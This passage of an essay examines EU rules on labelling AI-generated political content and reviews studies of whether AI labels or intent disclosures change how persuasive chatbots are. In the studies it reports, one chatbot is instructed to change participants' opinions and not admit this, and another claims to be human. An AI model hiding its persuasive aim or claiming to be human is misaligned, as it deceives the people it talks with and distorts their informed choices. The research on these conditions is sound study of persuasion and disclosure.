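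Satire also faces a lighter disclosure requirement. The law firm Bird & Bird cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines, an AI-altered image that puts a politician in a scene to criticise the politician's own decisions. The maker still has to disclose the AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A rival's mocking deepfake may therefore carry a more discreet label than the candidate's own flattering one. This difference is defensible because viewers rarely mistake a joke for a record of how somebody talks.

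The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before the rules began to apply. In June, it had introduced a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Ecovis' *AI made it?* (2026), chatbots already on the market got no extra time, while providers of existing generative systems had until 2 December to start marking their output.

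### The ban on manipulation

Ecovis also warns companies, "A label is not a license." A campaign can label a deepfake correctly and still break another rule, most obviously Article 5 of the same Act. Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort what people do. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

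An unlabelled video of the halting candidate might meet some of these conditions, since it is arguably deceptive and may lead a few voters to choose differently. But a regulator would also have to show that voting for somebody who turned out to speak badly did the voters, or anyone else, significant harm. In Indonesia, Farouk Muhammad couldn't even show that a flattering photograph had affected the vote. None of the four philosophical accounts of manipulation requires harm, so the law is much narrower than any of them.

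Other uses of a persona come closer to the ban. If a campaign used a cloned voice to phone confused elderly supporters and coax them into donating, the harm would be lost money, which is easier to prove than a badly informed vote. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age or disability. All of this applies whether or not the voice is more charismatic than the candidate's.

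### Naming the sponsor

Under Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, a political advertisement must be labelled as one and name its sponsor. If the campaign used personal data to choose who sees the advertisement, it must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. These disclosures cover who wants to influence voters and how they picked their audience, whereas Article 50 concerns what made the content.

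If the candidate's campaign paid to show the fluent video, viewers in the EU would get both kinds of information, but they wouldn't learn from either that the candidate speaks haltingly.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the advertising regulation doesn't cover chatbots, so a persuasive chatbot must be labeled as AI, but nobody has to disclose who deployed it or for what purpose. The Wisconsin bot could have complied with Article 50 without mentioning that its owners hoped to elect a particular judge.

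### One chatbot, three notices

In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether that gap matters. They recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each one of 60 policy issues, such as a flat rate of income tax. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with an OpenAI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers took the chatbot's instructions and the issues from the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team, choosing issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

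A third of the participants got no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that their partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with an extra box, which explained which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit this. The card also quoted the instructions.

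The chatbot was identical for everyone. The server that ran it didn't know which notice a participant had seen, so the bot couldn't adapt.

| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 494 | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

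The identity label had no measurable effect. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated its effect at 0.06 points and could rule out anything much larger than two points in either direction. People who saw the label did not feel colder towards the chatbot or find it more manipulative.

The most likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group with no label, 98 percent said so afterwards, presumably because few people write polished paragraphs of statistics on request. Nearly a third of that group falsely remembered seeing a label. Inattention can't explain the result, since almost everyone in the labelled group recalled the label.

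This is a slightly unfair test of the European rule, which exempts chatbots that are obviously AI. Lawmakers can say the label is for people who might be fooled, such as someone who answers a call in a cloned voice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept this argument for pictures and videos in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made them. Their experiment doesn't cover those.

The intent disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. People who had read it looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier, though, and didn't leave early. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice and were twice as likely to tell the chatbot they disagreed. About a fifth of them couldn't correctly recall the disclosure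 afterwards. Among those who took it in, it is estimated to have removed about 8.6 points of the shift in opinion.

This is roughly what Susser and colleagues would predict. It also suggests that people can adjust for an influence without ignoring the argument, since a shift of 6.3 points remained.

### What the halved effect leaves open

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim. Those orders may account for much of the disclosure's effect, because most people would be wary of someone who had been told to hide their purpose, whatever it was. A campaign that never gave its bot such an order could write a much milder notice, which might have a much smaller effect.

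The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices, just as hardly anyone now reads a cookie banner. A campaign could also misstate its intent in a disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these statements to be binding and open to audit. That would probably mean an official could compare the notice with the bot's real instructions.

The result is also hard to apply to a candidate's persona because the chatbot was told to build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals", so it had little charisma. Nobody knows whether being aware of a speaker's aim protects people as well against a warm persona as against a list of statistics.

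The other difficulty is that people who chat with a candidate's persona usually know already that the candidate wants their vote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored posts, in which disclosure changed people's responses when it revealed an intention they didn't know about and had little effect when the intention was obvious. Disclosing intent would probably affect responses more with a neutral-sounding "virtual assistant".

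### Labels on messages and bots that claim to be human

A label might matter more to people if it told them something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an argument, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

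Without a label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. So the AI label gave most people new information, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it. The messages moved support for the policies by almost ten points on average, but the gap between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. People who saw the AI label didn't judge the message less accurate, and they were no less willing to share it.

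So the label on the chatbot may have failed less because it was redundant than because readers who are given evidence can find a message convincing without caring who wrote it.

The null result has some weaknesses. Messages labeled as AI moved people about one point less than those labeled as human. That difference could easily be chance, but the gap was about three points among older participants. The label also described an *expert* AI model, which is more flattering than anything the European rules require. Gallegos and colleagues expect that an AI label would reduce persuasion more if the messages were personal, human-sounding appeals instead of dry, factual ones. That guess is untested, but it concerns the style that makes a speaker charismatic.

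The nearest evidence on a warmer style comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Its chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot's instructions, which drew on the training of door-to-door canvassers, were to listen, acknowledge people's emotions and build rapport by showing vulnerability. It introduced itself as an AI in one condition and as a human in another.

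The bot that claimed to be human and the one that was open about being an AI both raised support for the policy by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The difference between them was zero immediately after the chat and 0.02 points five weeks later, far too small to distinguish from chance. If participants saw through the claim to be human, as they probably would have in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of believing the partner is human. But it still suggests that a bot can be open about being an AI and get the full benefit of a sympathetic manner.

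Some earlier studies seem to suggest that people are less persuaded by messages they think an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people disliked vaccine messages more when the label credited an AI than when it credited the US public health agency. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. But both studies measured how people rated the messages, and Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely match how far a message changes opinions, so people can rate an argument lower because of its author and still be persuaded by it.

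### What people think of the sender

A campaign's reputation is also at stake. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them and imagine that a campaign on the opposite side had contacted them about it. The imagined contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and either offered information or openly tried to change the participant's mind.

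They call the worse ratings for open persuasion the persuasion penalty and the worse ratings for the chatbot the AI penalty. The table shows how far each penalty moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Judgement | Persuasion penalty, US | Persuasion penalty, UK | AI penalty, US | AI penalty, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contact threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
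| This is an acceptable way to campaign | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| The contact has a positive effect | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| I would avoid campaigns that do this | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| The organisation deserves distrust or sanctions | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| I would be interested in taking part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

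The AI penalty against the organisation is about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, a moderate effect. People seem to object to persuasion because it makes them feel pushed, and to AI more because they think campaigns shouldn't behave like this. On the survey item with that wording, the AI penalty was larger than the persuasion penalty in both countries.

The last row shows that people thought worse of a campaign that used a chatbot but were no less interested in talking to it, though few were keen to talk in either case. Vendors of political bots who judge their product by the number of replies would miss the harm to the campaign's image.

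Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalty for using AI to be larger when the contact was openly persuasive. Instead, the penalties for AI and persuasion added up in the United States and partly overlapped in Britain, so the AI penalty was generally largest when the contact only gave information. This is a problem for the most defensible kind of bot, one that explains a candidate's hospital plan in the third person and leaves voters to make up their own minds.

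Participants were reacting to a paragraph of description while thinking about an issue they cared about and a campaign they disagreed with. Supporters who try their own candidate's avatar may be much more forgiving.

### Flattering fakes and hostile fakes

An earlier American study is closer to the halting candidate's case because it asked about flattering deepfakes directly. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, described 15 campaign uses of AI to a representative sample of 1,199 people in April 2024. Each person judged nine of them. The figures are the shares who agreed that it worried them a lot or that campaigns should not act this way:

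| Use of AI | Worried | Not how campaigns should act |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes that make the campaign's own candidate look good | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Deepfakes that make an opponent look bad | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Robocalls that pretend to be the candidate or a volunteer | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Lifelike digital characters that answer voters' questions | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy documents | 62.9% | 55.1% |
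| Funny or fantastical pictures of candidates | 56.4% | 57.1% |

Americans disapproved of flattering deepfakes as much as hostile ones. This gives some support to Brazil's decision to treat them alike, and it is surprising because so little of American law deals with the flattering kind. Prabowo's cartoon would have fallen into the last row, where a smaller majority disapproved.

The wording may have pushed the numbers up. The description used the word "deepfakes" and didn't mention whether the candidate had agreed, whether the video carried a label or whether the flattering picture was accurate. Someone who imagined a candidate faking a rescue from a burning house would object more than someone who imagined a smoother delivery of the candidate's own script.

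In a further experiment, Jungherr and colleagues told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive AI use by candidates of one party. Partisans agreed that their own side had broken the rules of fair campaigning, but no group lowered its rating of the party responsible. In a separate experiment, reading about deceptive campaign uses did increase support for an immediate halt to developing powerful AI, which was 38 percent among people who had read about them and 29 percent among those who had read nothing.

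Voters may be harder on individual candidates than on parties. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that AI disclaimers on advertisements for invented candidates lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had run the advertisement. The penalty may have appeared there and not in the study of parties because nobody feels loyal to an invented candidate. If so, an AI label would hurt a little-known candidate for county treasurer more than a famous senator, even though the little-known candidate has the most to gain from a persona.

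### Changing minds and losing goodwill

An AI label can damage the reputation of the person who sent an argument without making the argument less convincing. Learning that software wrote a campaign's argument about hospital waiting times doesn't change the evidence, but the use of AI is directly relevant to whether the campaign treats people decently. One study in the 2024 survey found both reactions in the same people. Once they knew that an AI had written some advice, they thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice as highly as before and were just as willing to use it.

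The identity label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chat experiment did not make participants think worse of the campaign, although their study a few months earlier, which compared a chatbot with a human, had found a clear AI penalty. People probably penalise the use of AI itself, so the label only matters if it is how they find out. Everyone in the chat experiment could see that they were talking to an AI, so participants in all three groups presumably already thought less of the campaign.

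If this is right, how much a label hurts an AI persona depends on how well it would otherwise pass for a person. A label hurts a text bot little, but it hurts a realistic video more, because most viewers would have taken the video for a recording. The campaigns with the strongest reason to leave the label off are therefore the ones whose viewers most need it. In the United States, where most political advertisements made with AI carry no disclaimer, a campaign that labels its video may look worse than a rival that leaves the label off.

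Campaigns have even less reason to disclose intent voluntarily. In the chat experiment, disclosing it halved the chatbot's influence, made the campaign's methods seem less acceptable by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and increased support for penalties against the campaign by the same amount. Campaigns will probably disclose intent only if the law requires it, and the AI Act doesn't.

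The reassuring part of this evidence may not apply to a candidate's persona. A campaign for a policy can lose some goodwill and still persuade people. But the halting candidate's video is meant to make voters like the candidate, so a label that lowers their opinion of the candidate could cancel the benefit of the extra charisma, even if it changes no one's opinion about hospitals.

### A label on a more charismatic candidate

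None of these experiments labeled an AI persona that was more charismatic than the real, known candidate it represented. The chatbots were anonymous, Gallegos's messages had no speaker, and the New York University candidates were fictional. It isn't clear which way a label would shift people's responses to such a persona.

An AI label might cancel the gain from a persona's added charisma. The AI penalty against organisations is smaller than the effect of Antonakis's charisma training, but the two figures measure different things in different people, and a persona may gain less than a trained speaker. Voters could also feel cheated by a persona in a way they wouldn't by an anonymous bot, especially if they had already warmed to the candidate.

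Or the persona's charm might survive the label. The South Korean student who mistook AI Yoon for the real candidate still liked it better after he learned the truth. Chen's chatbot was just as effective when it disclosed that it was an AI. People may like a candidate more because of a likeable performance, even when they know an AI gave it, as the fundamental attribution error would predict.

A useful experiment would show each voter one of four videos of the same real candidate: an ordinary recording, a fluent AI version with no notice, the AI version with an AI label, or the AI version with a notice that the candidate speaks more hesitantly in person. Besides asking whether voters like the candidate, the researchers should ask how they expect the candidate to sound at a public meeting, because that is the belief the persona distorts. An AI label could make voters like the candidate less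 without correcting that belief.

The notice about how the candidate really speaks is the most likely to correct the belief, and no law described here requires it. It might also hurt an honest campaign the least, because voters who read that a candidate is nervous on camera but wrote the words themselves could easily think better of them for admitting it.
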